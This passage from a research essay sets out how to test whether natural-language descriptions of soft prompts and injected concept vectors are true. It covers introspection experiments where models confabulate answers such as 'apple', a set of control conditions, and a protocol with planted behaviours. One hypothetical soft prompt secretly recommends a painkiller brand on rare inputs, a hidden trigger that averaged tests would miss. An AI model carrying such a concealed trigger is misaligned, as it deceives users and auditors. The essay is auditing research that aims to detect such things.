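Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model and one of the two best in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the models in public use at the time never claimed to notice one. The vectors also didn't make Opus more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. But the wording of the question mattered here too. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the setup, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

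Random vectors are the most useful comparison here. They had to be larger to have any effect, and Opus then reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. For these vectors and for reversed concept vectors, the model named things such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no clear pattern. Lindsey suspects that it made these answers up. A model can evidently give a specific description of a meaningless vector.

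In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examined such wrong answers in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Llama's highest figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

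Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Qwen seems to treat it as a standard example of a word. With no injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and then guess a common, concrete word. They suggest that when the models do name the right concept, it is because the vector makes them more likely to write about it. That is good enough for someone who only wants to know what a vector contains, since the word still came from the vector. The difficulty is distinguishing such a word from a guess like "apple".

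Some of the reported injections may not be real detections either. At one strong setting, Qwen also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than for the main question at the same layer, but at many other layers Qwen was just as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

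Training can greatly improve a model's ability to detect and name injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which models with a small trained adapter detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts they had not seen in training, with no false alarms. The vectors in a soft prompt may be harder to name because, unlike all the vectors in that work, they do not come from ordinary words.

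### Four controls

These results suggest four controls for any study of soft-prompt descriptions. Each one repeats the procedure with something else in place of the trained vectors.

| In place of the trained vectors | If the description stays the same, it probably comes from |
|---|---|
| Nothing | the target prompt or the model's beliefs |
| Random vectors | the model's habit of explaining anything unusual |
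| The same soft prompt before training | the words or values the vectors started from |
| A soft prompt trained on another task | features that all trained prompts share |

The easiest control is to run the model without any vectors, and it is the only one the vision-language study used. It can't show what a model makes up when given an unfamiliar vector. Testing that requires random vectors. These should have the same length and spread as the trained ones, because Lindsey's random vectors had no effect until they were large enough. With patching, the random vectors should first pass through the lower layers, as the trained vectors do.

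The untrained prompt is most useful as a control when the vectors start from real words, as Gemma's neologisms did. If they start from random values, this control is much the same as the previous one. Ramati and colleagues used the untrained prompt as their baseline in the SNLI study.

The strictest control is a prompt trained for another task, because its vectors have been through the same training and are just as unlike ordinary words. It works best with both a distant task and a close one. A description that changes when a prompt for film reviews is replaced with one for news topics shows that the vectors convey the general subject. The description must also change between prompts for two grades of sentiment and five to show that the vectors convey the details.

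All the controls need the same target prompts, the same number of attempts and the same method of choosing the best description. Whoever rates the descriptions shouldn't know which ones are controls. The result to report is the difference between the real and control scores, averaged over several training runs. For example, if the description of a sentiment prompt scores 0.9 against the sentiment task, and the description of a news prompt scores 0.6 against the same task, only the difference of 0.3 depends on which prompt the model was given.

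## How a description can be tested

The four controls show whether a description depends on the trained vectors, but a description can depend on them and still be false. The table lists seven tests of whether a description is true, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Passing shows that | Failing may only mean that |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a known task description | the text resembles what the trainers intended | the text uses other words, or the prompt learned something else |
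| Plug-in test | the text produces the behaviour being scored | no text could produce that behaviour |
| Transfer to another model | the text works through a meaning that several models share | the second model handles the task differently |
| Fit to data | the text accounts for much of what the vector does on that data | a true text omits details that dominate the data |
| Reconstruction of the vector | the text holds information specific to that vector | the vector has details that don't affect behaviour |
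| Prediction on new inputs | a reader of the text knows what the vector will do | the reader misunderstood a true text |
| Editing the description | the text is tied to the part of the vector that causes the behaviour | the edit did not carry over to the vector |

### Overlap with a known description

Overlap scores require someone who already knows the task, and they can't show when a description reverses it. "Label good reviews positive and bad reviews negative" and "Label bad reviews positive and good reviews negative" contain the same words, so their ROUGE-1 is perfect. Six of the eight words also appear in the same order, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.75. The general translator averaged 0.238, so a description that gets the task backwards can score three times the translator's average.

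Low overlap doesn't prove a description is wrong either. Kongsomjit and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each true instruction, and the paraphrases worked about as well as the originals when used as prompts, with both scoring roughly 0.2.

### The share of the gap closed

A plug-in score means little without two others for comparison, one with no prompt and one with a reference, such as the vector itself or the original instruction. To account for both, one can report the share of the gap between them that the description closes, as Hewitt and colleagues did for their new words. This share is 0% if the description scores the same as no prompt and 100% if it matches the reference.

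The translator's 32% isn't comparable to the 83% that Gemma's long descriptions achieved, because it is 0.22 divided by 0.70, with no baseline subtracted. The generic prompt in that experiment asked the model to predict an output from an input, and even its answers will share some words with the right ones. If that prompt scored 0.10, the translator's descriptions would close 0.12 of a gap of 0.60, or 20%. If it scored 0.15, they would close 13%.

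The result also depends on the measure used. Two of the measures that Patel and colleagues propose, comparing task performance and comparing outputs, can disagree. Suppose that a soft prompt and its description each sort 80% of film reviews correctly as positive or negative. If they never fail on the same review, they disagree on 40% of the reviews, which only comparing outputs would reveal. Patel and colleagues compare outputs by averaging the squared differences between the model's raw scores for every vocabulary entry. However, adding the same number to all the raw scores from one of the two prompts can increase this measure without changing any probability. The KL divergence avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities.

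A description can also score well on a single measure by ruining the answer, for example if it produces random characters and these count as very wrong. For five more complex concepts, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemini rate each answer separately from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, fluency, and how well the answer followed the instruction. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. A trained word for the topic of payments got 2.00 for the concept but 1.56 for following instructions, and 1.54 overall. They scored trained words this way, but the same method would penalise a description that produces random characters.

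### Transfer to another model

A soft prompt normally works only in its host, so researchers can test only the text on a second model, not the vector. On GPT-4o-mini, all the fluent prompts in Kongsomjit and colleagues' comparison scored higher than they did on the host, but the descriptions from patching fell behind the generic prompt.

If a description also works on a second model, that doesn't show that a person would understand it, since the word "lack" shortens the answers of several models. It also doesn't show that the description of the vector is accurate, because a clear instruction for the wrong task transfers just as well.

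### Fit to data

SALVE's score compares a text with many outputs at once, including aspects of them that nobody thought to measure. Hu and colleagues report losses on 500 responses that they used neither to train the soft prompts nor to choose the texts. With losses, where lower is better, the share of the gap closed becomes

(loss with no prompt − loss with the text) / (loss with no prompt − loss with the true prompt).

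For SALVE's recovered prompts, this fraction is (0.523 − 0.437) / (0.523 − 0.410) = 0.086 / 0.113, or 76%. The remaining 0.027 approximates the KL divergence between the true prompt and the recovered one.

The table shows the same calculation for other methods. The last two columns give how often Qwen named the target animal as its favourite and what share of that gap each method closed.

| Text used as the system prompt | Loss | Share of loss gap | Names target animal | Share of behaviour gap |
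|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| True prompt | 0.410 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 76% | 88% | 89% |
| SALVE, best-of-N | 0.441 | 73% | 86% | 87% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 65% | 38% | 36% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 63% | 9% | 5% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | −25% | 9% | 5% |

A text can fit the data well without being a description. GBDA's texts close 63% of the gap in loss, but they are gibberish. Qwen's loss on them averages 12.93 per token, compared with 2.46 for SALVE's texts. A uniform distribution over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.9, so Qwen assigns GBDA's texts a lower probability than that distribution would. The texts evidently reproduce some patterns in the number sequences without conveying the preference behind them.

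A poor fit can be just as misleading. On the dog data, a variant of GBDA that favours fluent text had a loss of 0.536, worse than the 0.492 with no prompt. Yet its prompt led Qwen to choose dogs 25% of the time, compared with 11% with no prompt and 15% with ordinary GBDA.

Fit is more informative when a language model writes the candidates. While adjusting SALVE, Hu and colleagues consistently found that the settings that gave more interpretable prompts also gave lower losses on held-out data. It is sensible to compare losses only among readable texts.

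When a soft prompt's origin is unknown, there is no true prompt from which to get the 0.410, but the loss under the soft prompt's vectors can serve as the reference.

### Text that works and text that is true

A text can reproduce a vector's effect and still mislead a person. The "lack" answers are one example, and a more extreme one is "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", the film-review prompt from Patel and colleagues. Such texts pass the plug-in test but fail when a person has to use them to predict what the model will do.

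A text can also be accurate without reproducing the behaviour. The true instructions in Kongsomjit and colleagues' collection are correct by definition but work poorly as prompts. Likewise, telling a model in words to check its intermediate results reproduced little of the effect of the mathematics prompt that Zhang and colleagues trained.

One can test a description of this second kind by checking its claims against the vectors' behaviour, without putting the description in the prompt. To test the claim that the vectors make the model check intermediate results, one would count those checks in the model's answers with and without the vectors. If the vectors clearly increase the number of checks, the claim is true, even if the description works badly as an instruction.

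### Rebuilding the vector from the words

Another approach is to turn the description back into a vector and compare that vector with the original. The natural language autoencoders trained on Claude and other models use a separate reconstructor for this. Concept Lens, a method by Gong and colleagues, uses the model under study instead and needs very little training. It works on hidden states of ordinary text.

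Concept Lens builds on an existing tool, the lens, which ranks single vocabulary entries by how strongly a hidden state inclines the model towards them. The lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that represents how a small change at that state's layer affects the model's last hidden states on average. The model's output table then turns the result into a score for each entry.

One of the examples is a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model has to think of a black hole to get there. The method works as follows:

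1. Take high-ranking words from the lens as clues. Here "black" is in eighth place.
2. Give the model the sentence and a clue, and have it complete the clue in several ways, such as "black hole".
3. Put each candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember a concept and then mentions that Paris is the capital of France. Take the hidden states over the part about Paris, subtract what is usual at those positions, and average them. The result is a vector for the candidate.
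4. Pass the candidate's vector and the original hidden state through the lens, and score the candidate by how closely the two directions agree.

The score does not depend on how likely the model was to write the candidate. In all five models, when the right concept was on the list, ranking by this score put it in the top ten more often than ranking by likelihood did.

Gong and colleagues tested the rebuilt vectors on 500 words, such as "airport", that are single tokens in every model. They split each word into two tokens, built a vector from the two pieces, and found the closest match among the 500 original words. The match was correct 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model, while simpler ways of combining the pieces reached at most 66.8%.

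Concept Lens counts a concept as found if it reaches the top ten at any of several middle layers, so each concept has many chances to succeed. These extra chances explain almost none of the successes, because a random ranking would succeed on fewer than 0.1% of the sentences. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and swapped in the hidden state from a related sentence, the ranking shifted towards that sentence's concept. A description that changes with the hidden state can't have come from the candidate list alone.

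Comparing vectors can also test claims that never show up in a model's answers. In one pair of logic puzzles, Llama answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, although one puzzle contradicted itself. The top concept was "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the other. This is only one example, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows for certain which intermediate concepts a model uses. If a model can reach "event horizon" without using the concept of a black hole, then failing to find "black hole" is correct.

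Concept Lens would need some changes to work on soft prompts, because it uses the source text to write candidates and works with short phrases rather than whole instructions. One could take candidate instructions from another method and compare the hidden states each produces with those from the soft prompt. The comparison would have to exclude differences that don't affect behaviour.

### Predicting what the vector will do

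A description is useful if it helps someone predict what the model will write. To test this, one can show a reader the description, a new input and two answers, and ask which answer the model wrote with the vectors in place. Random guessing is right half the time. A second group of readers does the same task with a control description, and their accuracy shows how often readers can pick the right answer without the real description.

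Unlike the plug-in test, this test checks the vector's own behaviour and whether the reader understands the description. Most people given the description "Give me a lack answer" would make the wrong choice or none.

Hu and colleagues ran a coarser version of this test when they had Claude read recovered prompts and predict how training on the data would change a model. Claude predicted general traits rather than answers to particular questions. Their favourite-animal questions are also new inputs, because the search had used only number sequences, but they are still a plug-in test because they measure the recovered text's effect as a prompt.

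The most useful inputs for testing a description are those for which rival descriptions predict different answers. Hewitt and colleagues trained three new words together, one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. With the third word alone, 62.8% of the answers were short, so someone might describe it as another word for "short".

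If that description is right, combining the third word with the one for numbers should produce short answers about as often as asking for an answer that is both short and numerical, which did so 39.5% of the time. Only 3.9% of the answers to the combined words were short. The description fits the third word alone but fails badly in this combination, which an average over ordinary questions would not have revealed.

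### Changing the description

If a description captures the part of a vector that causes some behaviour, editing the description and changing the vector to match should change the behaviour in a corresponding way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they replaced the rabbit in a description with a mouse. Using the edited description as a prompt isn't enough, because that tests only the text.

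Gong and colleagues ran a larger test with pairs of sentences that ask for the same kind of fact but rely on different concepts. They removed the vector for one sentence's concept from that sentence's hidden states and added the vector for the other sentence's concept, leaving the text unchanged. They then checked the model's ten most likely next tokens. The ranges below cover five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and two versions of the lens.

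| Change to the hidden states | Partner's answer in the top ten | Original answer still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one concept and add the other | 28–61% | 4–32% |
| Add only | 20–58% | 8–49% |
| Remove only | 4–5% | 30–43% |
| Add a random vector of the same size | 2–5% | 90–97% |

The vectors clearly affect the answers in the intended direction. But the large effect of adding a concept doesn't show that the model was using the original one, since a strong enough vector can change an answer anyway. Removing the original concept is better evidence, and it does suppress the original answer. The random comparison covers only addition, though, so some of the effect of removal could come from disturbing the hidden states. Gong and colleagues also supplied the right concepts themselves, so the test checks the vectors built from those concepts, not the concepts the method finds by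 itself.

Suppose a soft prompt is described as "Answer in one sentence." To test this description, an experimenter could record the host model's hidden states with that text and with "Answer in three sentences.", subtract the first set from the second, and add the difference to the soft prompt's hidden states. If the answers grow to three sentences and otherwise stay the same, the description is probably tied to what controls their length. If the answers don't change, the description may be wrong, or the soft prompt may encode length differently from the written instructions.

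### Rare behaviour

Every test so far can miss something that a vector does only occasionally. Suppose a soft prompt is described as "Be concise." It does make the model answer concisely, but it also makes the model recommend one brand of painkiller whenever a user mentions a headache, which happens in 1% of questions.

Let r be the share of inputs that trigger the second behaviour, and k the size of the gap on those inputs relative to the others. If the description reproduces the vector perfectly on ordinary inputs and does nothing on the rare ones, the share of the gap it closes is

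(1 − r) / [(1 − r) + r · k].

With r = 0.01 and k = 1, this is 99%. Even if the vector changes the rare answers ten times as much as the others, it is still 91%. Both figures are above the 76% for SALVE's recovered prompts, which count as a success, so the description would pass even though it omits what an auditor wants to know.

A test can miss a behaviour that only questions about headaches trigger, because it might not include any. Hewitt and colleagues used 100 test questions. If 1% of questions trigger a behaviour, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 random questions will. SALVE scores its candidates on 256 examples, for which the chance is 8%. A 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once requires 299 questions, or about 300,000 if only one question in 100,000 triggers it.

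Hu and colleagues warn that a single recovered prompt may reflect only the most salient effects of a dataset. Their dilution experiment is partly reassuring. As they replaced more of the animal data with unrelated numbers, SALVE stopped naming the animal only at about the point where students trained on the mixture stopped showing the preference. But that preference had a faint influence on many examples, while the painkiller has a strong influence on very few. Mentioning the painkiller would therefore do little to lower the average loss, which the search uses to choose texts.

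It helps to look at individual inputs as well as the average. One can compute the KL divergence between the vector and its description on each input, sort the inputs by the result, and read the worst ones. If they all mention headaches, the description is missing something. Hu and colleagues suggest recovering several prompts instead of one, or dividing the data so that each part gets its own prompt. Neither approach helps with a trigger that is absent from the test data, so a description can only be called complete for a particular range of inputs.

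When a vector's training takes its description into account, the description needs a stricter test than any other vector's, because the training may have improved the description without making it more accurate.

### A protocol with planted contents

Completeness is much easier to measure when the experimenter has put the contents into the vector and knows what a full description should mention. A study along these lines could go as follows:

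1. Write about 20 system prompts. Include ordinary tasks, tasks with the labels swapped, prompts with several unrelated instructions, and prompts with an instruction that applies to 1% of inputs.
2. For each one, train three soft prompts from different random values to imitate the host model under that system prompt. Test every planted behaviour directly, and strike from the list any that the vectors failed to learn.
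3. Add decoys by training some soft prompts to perform a planted task while staying close to the embeddings of an irrelevant text, as Khashabi and colleagues did. A method that reports the irrelevant text has read the vectors' position and missed their effect.
4. Fix the wording of the request, the layers, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing a description, using separate soft prompts. Then collect descriptions of the trained vectors and of the control vectors.
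5. Split each description into single claims, and have raters who don't know where it came from mark every claim as true, false or too vague to judge.
6. Run the plug-in, prediction and editing tests, and report rare behaviours separately.

Step 5 produces two numbers, the share of the planted behaviours that the description identifies and the share of its claims that are true. If a soft prompt has three planted behaviours, and a description makes four claims of which two correctly identify different behaviours, the shares are two thirds and one half.

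Researchers have already done much of this in separate studies. Hu and colleagues used known system prompts, repeated runs and new questions, and Hewitt and colleagues ran plug-in tests on planted behaviours. Kongsomjit and colleagues used prompts whose tasks were known. This is a weaker standard than knowing the contents, because a prompt trained on a task may encode a shortcut instead. The vision-language study included a no-vector control. Gong and colleagues rebuilt vectors and edited concepts, but only in hidden states of ordinary text.

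None of these experiments planted a behaviour that appears on only 1% of inputs, or scored descriptions of soft prompts claim by claim for both coverage and truth. The compute required is manageable. One SALVE run took about 1.5 hours on an A100 GPU, so three soft prompts for each of 20 system prompts would take about 90 GPU-hours, not counting the controls.
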